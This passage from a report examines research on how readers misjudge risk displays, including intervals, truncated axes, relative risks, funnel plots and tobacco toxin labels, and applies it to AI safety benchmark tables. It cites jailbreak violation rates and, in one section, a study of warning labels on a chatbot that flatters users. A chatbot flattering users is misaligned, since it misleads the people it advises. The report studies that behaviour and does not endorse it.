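If readers do mistake the value a bar shows for a maximum, the error would matter most for scores that combine several hazards. In the MLCommons jailbreak test, the overall violation rate on disguised prompts was 18.65%, but the rate for non-violent crimes was 20.45%. A reader who took the overall rate as a maximum would wrongly assume that no hazard had a rate above 18.65%.

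*Error Bars Considered Harmful* (Correll and Gleicher, 2014) compared bar charts with error bars to modified box plots, gradient plots and violin plots in a series of online experiments. The modified box plots showed the 50% interval as a box and the 95% interval as whiskers. As values become less plausible, the colour of a gradient plot fades and the shape of a violin plot narrows. People's judgements and predictions agreed better with the statistics when they used gradient or violin plots than when they used bar charts with error bars. In a conference presentation, Correll and Gleicher (2013) reported that viewers of ordinary error bars failed at the most basic level, which is to be less confident when the margin of error is larger.

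Arawjo has adapted the gradient plot for AI results as a "smudge plot", which is solid over the 95% interval, then fades to 20% opacity at the edge of the 99% interval and 2% at the edge of the 99.9% interval. For model A, with 8 violations on 400 prompts, the solid part would run from 1.0% to 3.9%, and the smudge would fade almost to nothing at 5.9%. The gradual fade avoids suggesting that a rate of 3.8% is possible and 4.0% is not.

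Arawjo expects people to read smudge plots without practice, but reports no test of them with readers. The original gradient plots were tested with readers, on charts with a few groups. A safety table might have 15 or 50 models, and with that many, the fading part could be too small to see. A smudge plot also shows each model's uncertainty separately, so readers can't tell from it whether two models failed on the same prompts.

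### Intervals that make a difference look larger

Confidence intervals can mislead readers. Hofman and colleagues ran two large experiments on people's beliefs about a treatment and what they would pay for it, using a made-up sport in which whoever slides a boulder farthest across ice wins 250 "Ice Dollars". The treatment was a special boulder that participants could rent before facing an equally skilled opponent. The standard boulder slid 100 metres on average and the special one 104, but individual slides varied so much that the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

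Hofman and colleagues had 1,743 participants after removing people who failed an attention check. One group saw 95% confidence intervals for the two boulders' average slides. Each interval was based on 1,000 slides, so it extended only about a metre either side of the average, and the two intervals were well apart. The other group saw 95% *prediction intervals*, which cover 95% of single slides. These extended 30 metres either side and overlapped almost completely.

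People who saw confidence intervals thought the special boulder would win 86% of the time, against 67% for those who saw prediction intervals. They were willing to pay 80 Ice Dollars to rent it, against 50, though the rental was worth only 17.5 to someone maximising expected winnings. The effect was large for belief (*Cohen's d* = 1.29) and medium for willingness to pay (0.57), where *Cohen's d* is the gap between two groups divided by the typical spread of individual answers.

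Adding the missing information to the caption helped only partly. When the text described both kinds of interval, the effects fell to 0.40 and 0.36, so readers gave the picture more weight than the caption. Some readers will probably miss or underuse an important caveat that a publisher puts below a chart.

The second experiment, with 1,830 participants after exclusions, tested two more displays. One kept the confidence intervals but widened the axis from a few metres to 60, and the other was an animation of single slides. Average willingness to pay for the 104-metre boulder was:

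| Display | Ice Dollars |
|---|---|
| Confidence intervals, narrow axis | 88 |
| Confidence intervals, wide axis | 70 |
| Prediction intervals | 52 |
| Animated single slides | 49 |
| Expected gain from renting | 17.5 |

The wider axis halved the gap between confidence and prediction intervals in what people would pay, but it only slightly improved their estimates of the chance of winning. Hofman and colleagues also tested a much better boulder, which would win 76% of the time. People who saw prediction intervals or animations raised their estimates by 10 points. Those who saw confidence intervals raised theirs by 3 points, and many of them had already rated the weaker boulder as nearly certain to win.

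In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023) ran three similar experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. These experts also overestimated treatment effects when a chart showed only the uncertainty of the average, and did better when it showed how much individual outcomes varied as well.

Readers could make the same mistake with safety scores from large tests. Suppose two models have violation rates of 2% and 3% on the same 12,000 prompts. The models must have had the same result on at least 95% of the prompts. But their intervals, 1.8% to 2.3% and 2.7% to 3.3%, are clearly separate, so a reader might conclude that the second model is much more dangerous on any given request. A prediction interval would be useless here, because a single answer either violates or doesn't, but a publisher could give the same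 information by stating how many prompts each model did better on.

Confidence intervals can still be the right choice. Hofman and colleagues asked about one person's next slide, and they note that policymakers may care more about the average over a group. A company that will handle a million requests also needs to consider the average, so a one-point difference in the violation rate matters to it even though most single requests would come out the same.

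In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested eight chart designs online: intervals, animations, smooth density curves and dot-based versions of those curves, each with and without a mark for the average. Marking the average slightly biased both estimates and decisions, and the design that produced the least biased estimates was not the one that produced the best decisions. A publisher should therefore be wary of choosing a chart design based on a comprehension test alone.

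### Where the axis starts

Cutting off the bottom of an axis makes small differences look large. In *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?*, Pandey, Rall and colleagues (2015) asked online participants to rate, from slight to substantial, how much better the drinking water was in one fictional town than in another. Participants rated the difference as larger when the bars started above zero, even though the axis showed its true values. The ratings measured what participants believed about the difference.

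Yang, Vargas-Restrepo and colleagues (2021), in *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*, tested whether a warning helps people read truncated bar charts. Over five studies, 83.5% of participants saw larger differences in truncated charts than in full ones. Explaining the truncation reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Graph-reading skill didn't predict susceptibility, whereas Okan and colleagues found in their work on bars that skill increased the error. Doctoral students were susceptible too, though those in quantitative fields were slightly less so when they had no warning.

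These participants could all have ignored the bars and read the axis, but they didn't. This suggests that viewers of OpenAI's GPT-5 chart, whose bars contradicted the printed numbers, might have relied on the bars. Nobody tested those viewers, and that chart printed the numbers next to the bars instead of along the axis, which could have made readers rely on the numbers more.

Requiring every axis to start at zero can make a gap that might matter hard to see. Suppose a publisher charts the share of safe answers, 98.0% for model A and 96.5% for model B, on an axis where 100% is 10 centimetres high. If the axis starts at zero, the bars differ by only 1.5 millimetres. If it starts at 95% and the chart stays the same height, A's bar is 6 centimetres tall and B's is 3, which exaggerates the gap by making A look twice as safe.

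In *Truncating the Y-Axis: Threat or Menace?*, Correll, Bertini and Franconeri (2020) argue against a universal rule for where the y-axis starts. They say the axis should reflect the size of difference that would matter to the reader. But in their experiments, cut-off axes made differences look larger in line charts as well as bar charts, even when the design made the cut obvious. Removing the bars is therefore not enough to make a cut-off axis safe.

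Charting violation rates instead of safe answers avoids most of this dilemma, but the publisher still has to choose the top of the axis. On an axis from 0% to 5%, A's bar would be 4 centimetres tall and B's 7. On one from 0% to 100%, they would be 2 and 3.5 millimetres tall. Starting the axis at zero doesn't determine where it should end, and the boulder experiment shows that the range of an axis affects what people believe even when a chart has no bars. Publishers who draw several charts of the same hazard can at least use the same range for each.

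### Ratios, percentages and counts

CAISI's statement that DeepSeek's model was "12 times more likely" to follow malicious instructions gave a ratio without the rates. The best evidence on how people read such statements is from medicine. The Cochrane review *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* (Akl, Oxman and colleagues, 2011) combined 35 studies of health professionals and patients or other consumers.

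If a treatment cuts the risk of a disease from 4% to 2%, the relative reduction is 50% and the absolute reduction is 2 percentage points. On average, participants understood the two formats about equally well (a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of −0.39 to 0.43). But they perceived reductions in relative form as larger, by 0.41 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.79), and found them more persuasive, by 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81). So the relative format mainly affected people's beliefs and stated intentions, and it could influence even those who answered questions about it correctly.

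The interval for perceived size almost reaches zero, and the studies mostly used hypothetical decisions. They also concerned the benefits of treatment, whereas a safety table compares hazards between products. Even so, the review supports the suspicion that "75% more violations" makes the gap between models A and B seem larger than "1.5 percentage points" does. The same applies to CAISI's ratio only if the rates were low. If they were 96% and 8%, the gap would look alarming whether reported as a ratio or as a difference of 88 points.

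Giving only the absolute difference can also skew readers' judgment. An increase from 0.1% to 0.2% is a tenth of a percentage point, which sounds negligible, but for a hazard as serious as weapons instructions, a buyer may need to know that the rate doubled. The review compared one format with the other, so it can't show that either is right on its own.

Akl and colleagues also found that people understood natural frequencies (counts such as "18 of 20 people") better than percentages, by 0.69 standard deviations (0.45 to 0.93). This evidence is about diagnostic and screening tests, where people have to combine the share of people who have a disease with the test's error rates. Interpreting results from a judge that flags harmful answers is a very similar task. For example, "the judge flagged 18 of the 20 violating answers and 29 of the 980 safe ones" is easier to work with than a catch rate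 of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. It is less clear from this result whether counts also help with a plain violation rate, which needs no such combination.

### Whether stating uncertainty costs trust

Publishers may fear that an interval will make a result look unreliable. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. Participants read facts on subjects such as unemployment, immigration and global warming. Some saw only the fact, while others also saw a numerical range or a verbal caution that the true figure could be higher or lower. One of the experiments ran on the BBC News website.

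People in these experiments noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A range like "between 1.0% and 3.9%" therefore reduces trust less than a vague caution like "results may vary", and it gives readers more information.

Most of these facts were official or scientific statistics, whereas a developer that publishes its own safety scores has an interest in the result. Readers may therefore start with less trust, and an interval could reassure them or give them a reason to dismiss the score. The experiments also measured belief and did not test whether readers used the range correctly when comparing two numbers.

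*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that warning labels changed people's beliefs about a chatbot but had little effect on how far they followed its advice. In the study, 2,610 people received advice from a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Some saw a label that disclosed this tendency, some saw a stronger label that also described its impact, and others saw a basic AI disclosure or no label. The two labels about flattery lowered trust in the chatbot's morality by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and its perceived objectivity by 0.11. The change in perceived objectivity was below 0.15, the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

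The labels contained no scores, and participants did not have to choose between chatbots. But a publisher who asks readers whether they noticed a caution added to a safety table would be measuring the outcome that changed in this study and missing the one that did not.

### League tables and funnel plots

Hospitals have been publicly compared for longer than AI models have, and researchers have tested alternatives to ranking them. A league table lists hospitals from best to worst, so one is always at the bottom, even if all the differences are due to chance. A control chart has a line at the average and limits on each side, and only the hospitals beyond the limits stand out.

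Marshall, Mohammed and Rouse (2004), in *A randomized controlled trial of league tables and control charts as aids to health service decision-making*, gave health service decision-makers hospital outcomes as either league tables or control charts. Those with control charts identified fewer hospitals for further investigation. The trial measured the kind of choice participants make in their jobs, although their choices in the trial had no real consequences. Fewer investigations are an improvement only if the extra ones would have been false alarms. Many of them probably would be, because league tables don't distinguish poor performance from bad luck.

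A *funnel plot* is a control chart for results based on different amounts of data. Each hospital, or model, is a dot. Its horizontal position is the size of the sample and its height is the rate. If the average rate is θ and a model answered n prompts, the 95% limits are:

θ ± 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ) / n)

The limits are wide for small samples and narrow for large ones, which gives the plot its funnel shape. Many funnel plots add a second pair of limits, using 3.09 instead of 1.96. If every true rate equals the average, 99.8% of results should fall between these wider limits. Among 40 equally safe models, about two would fall outside the 95% limits by chance, but usually none would fall outside the 99.8% limits.

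With an average violation rate of 2%, the limits are:

| Prompts | 95% limits | 99.8% limits |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.6% to 3.4% | 0% to 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% to 2.9% | 0.6% to 3.4% |
| 12,000 | 1.7% to 2.3% | 1.6% to 2.4% |

A score of 3.5% is inside the outer limits on 400 prompts and outside them on 1,000. A score of 2.5% on 12,000 prompts is outside them as well, although it is lower. A ranking by score would put the models in the opposite order of how strong the evidence against them is. (For small tests at low rates, exact binomial limits are better than this formula, which sets the upper limit slightly too low.)

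Rakow, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The pros and cons of funnel plots as an aid to risk communication and patient decision making*, showed 172 lay participants funnel plots of surgical survival or death rates, asked them questions about the content, and had them make hypothetical choices between hospitals. Participants generally understood the plots well.

*The use of control charts by laypeople and hospital decision-makers for guiding decision making* (Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev, 2017) compared funnel plots with league tables in one of two experiments on lay people and hospital staff. Both groups identified unusual hospitals more accurately with the funnel plot, but had limited success using this information to decide such things as where to go for treatment or whether to investigate. The trial by Marshall and colleagues, however, did find an effect on decisions about investigation.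 The results may differ because of the participants or the wording of the task. Together, they support using funnel plots to find outliers more strongly than using them to make choices.

Buyers usually compare AI models to choose one, and funnel plots have further drawbacks for this purpose. Two models inside the limits can still differ from each other. For example, if two models score 1.2% and 2.8% on 1,000 separate prompts each, both scores are within the 95% limits, but the gap between them is 2.6 standard errors. The rank intervals described earlier would suit this comparison better, but none of these experiments tested them on readers.

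Funnel plots also work best when most results are close to the average, and AI models' results often aren't. In Cisco's test, attack success rates ranged from 26% to 100%, so most models would probably fall outside any limits around the average, and the plot would do little to narrow a buyer's choice. If every model answers the same number of prompts, all the dots line up above one point on the horizontal axis and the limits no longer form a funnel. The plot then reduces to a simple control chart, with two horizontal limits across a list of models, which is the format Marshall and colleagues tested.

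### Fewer numbers, and numbers that point the same way

Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2007), in *Less is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers*, showed about 300 working-age adults tables of hospital quality. Participants understood more and made better choices when the table had only the most relevant information. They also did better when a higher number always meant better quality, such as when staffing was given as nurses per 100 patients instead of patients per nurse. Making the meaning of the important figures easier to see also helped. The benefits tended to be greatest for people who had trouble with numbers.

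The finding about direction is a reason to avoid violation rates, where lower is better. A publisher could print the share of safe answers instead, but then a fourfold difference between models, such as 1% versus 4%, would appear as 99% versus 96%. Peters and colleagues tested staffing and quality figures for hospitals, not failure rates close to zero, so their result doesn't show which version people would read more accurately. It is better evidence against mixing directions in one table, as OpenAI did in the GPT-5 system card. A table of violation rates and refusal rates on harmless requests can keep one direction, since lower is better for both.

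The finding about relevance complicates the case for listing prompts, judges, attempts and settings in a safety table. Those details determine whether two scores are comparable, but each extra column may make the table harder for the least skilled readers to use. The hospital tables had no equivalent of a judge or a number of attempts, so the experiment can't show which details a lay reader could do without. A publisher could test a full table against a short one with the same results, and count how many readers of each notice that two of the scores aren't comparable.

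## Brand-by-brand cigarette toxin figures and what smokers make of them

In 2009, the US Congress ordered the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to publish the quantities of harmful chemicals in every brand and subbrand of tobacco product, "in a format that is understandable and not misleading to a lay person". The law led researchers to test what lay people conclude when they compare products by a laboratory measure of hazard. This kind of experiment is missing for AI models. The researchers had reason to expect that people would misread the figures, because smokers had misread an earlier one, the tar number, for decades.

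### How machine tar numbers misled smokers

The US Federal Trade Commission began testing cigarettes for tar and nicotine in 1964 (O'Connor, Kozlowski and colleagues, 2006, *Relationship between constituent labelling and reporting of tar yields among smokers*). A machine smoked each brand with a fixed pattern of puffs, and the Commission published the amounts of tar and nicotine in the smoke. Manufacturers used the numbers in advertisements, and many governments later required them on packs.

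The numbers measured what the machine took in, which was a poor guide to what a person would inhale. Hammond and White (2012) give two reasons in *Improper disclosure*. Most smokers puff much harder than the standard test does. Manufacturers also put tiny ventilation holes in filters, which lower the machine's reading, but a person gets much more from the same cigarette. Mendel, Baig and colleagues (2018) note in *Brand switching and toxic chemicals in cigarette smoke* that smokers who change brands sometimes compensate by inhaling more deeply or smoking more. Cigarettes with low tar numbers are therefore no less harmful than those with high ones. Yet by 1998, so-called light brands made up 82% of the market.

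The machine test measured the wrong thing, so repeating it wouldn't have helped. A narrow interval around each tar number might even have made the numbers look more trustworthy. Measuring what smokers absorb requires biomarkers, chemical traces in the body.

Smokers could choose a brand for its tar level without knowing the figure. In 2004, O'Connor and colleagues asked 6,679 smokers in four countries to give the tar level of their cigarettes without looking at the pack. Only a third gave a number, with the share ranging from 9.2% in the United States, where packs rarely showed one, to 68.2% in Australia. Nearly a quarter said they had chosen their brand for its tar or nicotine level, but fewer than half of these could give a tar number. They may have relied on words such as "light" or on the colour of the pack. An AI buyer who remembers that a model was rated "Very Good" but not its violation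 rate would be in much the same position.

Governments tried two remedies. Canada printed a range for each chemical, such as 4–12 mg of tar, to show that one brand could deliver different amounts. The low figure came from the standard test and the high figure from a more intensive one. Australia removed the numbers in March 2006 and replaced them with a description of what the chemicals do.

Hammond and White compared both remedies with the European Union's label, which had a single number for each chemical. In 2007 they recruited 603 adults in Ontario shopping malls, about half of them smokers, and showed them pairs of packs, one a 4-mg tar product and the other a 10-mg product. Participants chose the pack they would buy to reduce their health risks, or answered "no difference", which was correct.

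| Label | Chose the 4-mg pack | Chose the 10-mg pack | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, single numbers | 89.5% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Canada, ranges | 82.9% | 11.5% | 5.7% |
| Australia, no numbers | 16.6% chose one or the other | | 83.4% |

The ranges hardly increased the share of correct answers and mostly moved people from one wrong answer to the other. The two packs' ranges probably overlapped, since a range of 4–12 mg would overlap with any that started at 10. If so, most participants ignored the overlap, whereas many readers of scientific charts make the opposite mistake of treating any overlap as a tie. The ranges showed the results of two smoking routines, not statistical uncertainty, so the responses are only weak evidence of how lay people would read confidence intervals.

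The two Australian packs had identical labels, so the much better Australian result shows that people mostly don't invent a difference when labels give them nothing to compare. Whether they would compare products well if the labels differed wasn't tested.

About 75% of participants thought the Canadian label gave the most useful information, but 62% found it the hardest to understand. Hammond and White also cite a 2003 Canadian survey in which 80% of smokers didn't understand the numbers on packs, though more than half said they would use them to find a less harmful brand. Asking readers which display they find most useful is therefore a poor way to choose one.

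Brazil, Venezuela, Thailand and Uruguay also replaced numbers with descriptions, and Canada did so in 2012. Not every country removed the numbers. *Machine-assessed tar yield marketing on cigarette packages* examines how manufacturers used tar numbers as branding on packs in two South Korean cities.

### What smokers say they would do

Mendel and colleagues surveyed smokers about switching brands, 1,151 of them by phone and 1,561 online. They randomly assigned each person to one of six chemicals and asked what the person would do on learning that their cigarettes had "a lot more" of it than others. These are the shares who said they might switch or definitely would:

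| Chemical | Phone | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 61% | 71% |
| Carbon monoxide | 70% | 88% |
| Lead | 73% | 90% |
| Formaldehyde | 76% | 88% |
| Arsenic | 76% | 92% |
| Ammonia | 76% | 87% |

The wording about the amount was the same for everyone, so the differences between rows come from the name of the chemical and chance. The share of people persuaded was 15 points higher for arsenic than for nicotine on the phone, and 21 points higher online. Readers of a safety table with columns for weapons and financial advice might likewise react to the headings as well as the numbers.

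The high percentages are weak evidence of how smokers would respond to a real table. The scenario was hypothetical, and nobody saw a table, a quantity or a rival brand. Saying that one "might" switch involves no commitment, but Mendel and colleagues counted it the same as "definitely". They also had no comparison group told that all cigarettes had similar amounts, so the results don't show how many people would have considered switching anyway.

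Past behaviour is stronger evidence. In the surveys, 43% of smokers reached by phone and 28% of those online said they had already changed brand or style to reduce their health risk. These answers rely on memory, but they show that many smokers act on the belief that some cigarettes are safer. The smokers weren't reacting to a government table, because none existed.

### What numbers add to an insert

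*Evaluation of strategies to communicate harmful and potentially harmful constituent (HPHC) information* (Salloum, Louviere and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of quantities with a discrete choice experiment. Participants chose repeatedly between options whose features varied, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected their choices. Of the 1,212 participants, all from an online consumer panel, 725 were aged 18 to 29 and either smoked or were susceptible to starting, and 487 were smokers aged 30 to 64.

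Each participant saw eight pairs of cigarette packs from four brands, with high or low tar levels. The packs came with an insert about harmful chemicals, which included numbers for some participants but not for others. The inserts also either listed the chemicals or grouped them by the diseases they cause. For each pair, participants said which pack was more harmful and which gave them more reason not to smoke, and they could answer "no difference" to either question.

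Participants were more likely to pick high-tar packs as more harmful, and even more likely to do so when the insert included numbers. The numbers therefore seem to have reinforced a false belief that people already held. AI buyers may likewise have opinions about developers before they see any scores, and could take a small difference in the expected direction as confirmation.

Insert statements that linked a chemical to a disease did more than a simple warning to motivate people not to smoke. This suggests that an insert can usefully name chemicals without comparing their amounts.

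### One brand alone and two side by side

The law requires figures for every brand, but a website could show them one brand at a time. Lazard, Byron and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating about Chemicals in Cigarette Smoke*, tested this approach with 1,441 American adults and adolescents. Most saw a mock webpage about a fictitious brand, and a control group saw no page. The page listed 20 chemicals in one of three formats: names only, names with ranges, or names with coloured dots that meant "safe", "risky" or "dangerous".

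People who saw any version of the page correctly answered 48% to 54% of questions about which chemicals are in smoke, compared with 28% in the control group. Smokers who saw a page also had stronger intentions to quit. But 5% to 23% of viewers, depending on the statement, wrongly agreed that the brand differed from others in its harm or chemicals. The format made no difference to these errors.

Mistakes were far more common when people saw two brands together. Byron, Lazard and Brewer (2022), in *Is a cigarette brand with fewer chemicals safer?*, showed mock brands A and B side by side and asked which would be more likely to cause health problems. One had generally higher quantities, but a toxicologist had confirmed that the difference didn't matter for health. They ran the experiment on 604 online volunteers and on a national sample of 1,440. These are the shares who wrongly thought the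 brand with more chemicals was riskier:

| Format | Online volunteers | National sample |
|---|---|---|
| No quantities | 1% | 1% |
| Checklist of chemicals present | Not tested | 65% |
| Exact quantities | 70% | 67% |
| Ranges | 64% | 67% |
| Coloured dots | 68% | 75% |

Without quantities, 98% correctly answered that there was no difference, but only 17% to 30% did when quantities were shown. Ranges did little to prevent wrong answers, which matches the Canadian result. The dots didn't help either, although participants in the webpage study had rated them the clearest and most useful format.

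The national samples in the two studies are nearly identical in size, average age and smoking rate, so they probably contain mostly the same people. A difference between the groups is therefore unlikely to explain the jump in errors, although the questions also changed. Byron and colleagues think errors jumped because a number is hard to interpret alone but means more to people when they can compare it with another. For example, few people know whether 17 micrograms of a chemical is a lot, but anyone can see that it is more than 12.

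Byron and colleagues also asked the smokers in the national sample whether they would change brands. When the other brand had fewer chemicals, 59% to 79% of those who saw quantities said they would, depending on the format, compared with 13% of those who saw none. Some smokers will therefore say yes without any information about amounts, which helps correct the figures from Mendel and colleagues. Only 131 smokers answered this version of the question, or about 26 per format, which is too few to show that one format was worse than another.

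Even if a publisher gives each brand its own page, readers can still compare brands side by side by opening two browser windows, and anyone can copy the figures into a table on another site. Byron and colleagues suggest that a disclaimer such as "No brand is safer than any other brand" might correct some of the errors, though they doubt it and didn't test one. Readers of a copied table would see the disclaimer only if whoever copied the figures included it. AI developers face the same problem when others copy scores from several system cards into one chart.

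University of North Carolina researchers led three of these studies (the switching survey, the webpage study and the side-by-side experiment). Other teams led the Ontario and insert experiments, and their results were in the same direction, so the finding doesn't depend on one group's methods.

### What "understandable and not misleading" means

The North Carolina researchers commissioned a legal review of the law's wording before designing their surveys. *Communicating Tobacco Product Information to the Public* (Berman, Byron and colleagues, 2017) reports the results.

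They argue that understanding a figure takes more than being able to repeat it. A smoker may read that a cigarette's smoke contains 100 micrograms of acrolein without knowing how much is typical, what acrolein does to the body or what to do about it. The FDA's rules for other products support a demanding standard for understanding. Tampon packaging, for example, must mention toxic shock syndrome and explain how large the risk is, what the warning signs are and how to reduce the danger. A safety benchmark's violation rate of 2%, published on its own, would probably not meet that standard.

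Under US food and drug law, an accurate statement can still be misleading, and so can a label that leaves out material facts. Berman and colleagues cite a drink labelled "100% Cranberry Pomegranate Flavored Juice Blend". It was all juice, but little of it was cranberry or pomegranate, and a federal court ruled that the label was probably misleading. FDA rules for prescription drug advertisements also prohibit tables and graphs that distort the differences between products. Those rules don't apply to AI companies, but if they did, OpenAI would have had trouble defending its mislabelled GPT-5 deception chart.

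A lay person is someone without expert knowledge. Berman and colleagues want the FDA to also consider people who have difficulty with reading or numbers, as well as adolescents, because most smokers start before age 18.

Under their proposed test, a display would be misleading if it led a significant number of people to change their behaviour in ways that brought no health benefit or did harm. The obvious example is a smoker who was planning to quit but instead switches to a brand with less acrolein.

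This test creates a problem that better design may not solve. People generally expect the information they are given to be useful, so if a government agency lists toxins by brand, readers will assume that the differences between brands matter. But the evidence is that they don't, so readers have understood the list correctly only if they conclude that it doesn't help them choose a brand. Berman and colleagues call this result odd and doubt that the FDA will ever find a format that works.

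Readers of AI benchmark tables could have the same expectation. If a publisher ranks 2.3% and 2.5% separately, readers may assume the publisher considers the difference meaningful. A caution in small type would then have to correct an impression created by the table's layout.

Berman and colleagues suggest that if brand figures inevitably mislead, the FDA could publish more general figures, such as totals across brands, and give the brand data to researchers on request. They thought the courts would accept this because judges usually deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024, so this approach is now legally riskier.

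### The missing list

The FDA was supposed to publish the brand list by June 2012. By then it had identified 93 harmful or potentially harmful chemicals and asked companies to report quantities for 20 of them. In 2013, two of its advisory committees concluded that the agency had no adequate way to present the figures to the public. The FDA project record *Harmful and Potentially Harmful Constituents* (2021) describes plans for a website where people could search by brand and subbrand.

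The list still doesn't appear to exist. In spring 2026, *Harmful and Potentially Harmful Constituents (HPHCs)*, the FDA's main page on the subject, stated that the agency "continues to research" how to present the levels in each brand. The page names the chemicals, including 18 added in April, and explains why each is listed, but gives no brands or quantities. Almost 14 years after the deadline, the FDA has in effect chosen to withhold the comparison.

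### How far the comparison with AI holds

Cigarette tar tests and AI safety benchmarks are both proxies for harm in actual use, and their results can improve without the product becoming safer. Ventilated filters lower the tar reading on a smoking machine, but smokers compensate by inhaling harder. Similarly, a developer can lower a model's violation rate by training it to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak, but a user who is refused can reword the request and try again. The history of tar numbers is therefore a good reason not to treat a violation rate as a measure of harm.

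Cigarette brands hardly differ in harm, so researchers could count "no difference" as the right answer every time. The analogy is limited because AI models can differ widely. In Cisco's test, for example, DeepSeek R1 was far easier to jailbreak than o1-preview, so a reader who saw no difference between them would be wrong.

The side-by-side experiment shows that people readily infer a difference in risk from a difference in quantity. It can't show whether they would distinguish a large difference from a trivial one, because nobody saw a large one. If the brands really had differed in harm, the 67% of the national sample who chose the brand with higher quantities would have been right, the 98% of the control group who saw no difference would have been wrong, and the same answers would have counted as a success for publishing numbers. An equivalent experiment on AI scores would need some pairs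 of models that clearly differ and some that don't, and it would have to count both how often people miss a real difference and how often they see one that isn't there.

Withholding AI comparisons would prevent one kind of mistake but cause the other, and it wouldn't leave readers neutral. A survey abstract in NAQC's *Newsroom*, a bulletin on tobacco research, reports that 15.3% of American smokers believed "organic" tobacco products were less harmful. Among smokers of Natural American Spirit, a brand that uses the word, the figure was 34.0%. Some may have chosen the brand because they already believed this, but none needed a table of toxins to believe it. But in *Effects of cigarette package colors and warning labels*, a trial with Marlboro smokers, most participants had correct beliefs about their cigarettes at the start, and the rest were mainly unsure, especially about tar. Without published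 safety scores, AI buyers would presumably also rely on advertising and reputation, or be unsure.

The mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. A smoker who changes brands instead of quitting gives up a large health benefit and gains nothing. A company that picks a model with a 2.0% violation rate over one with 3.5%, when the gap is noise, may lose very little. It loses more if the chosen model is more expensive or refuses more harmless requests, or if the company drops its own safeguards because it trusts the score. Overlooking a gap as large as the one in Cisco's test could be much worse. Publishers of AI scores therefore have less reason than the FDA to treat every difference readers perceive as a failure, and more reason to make sure readers notice the large ones.
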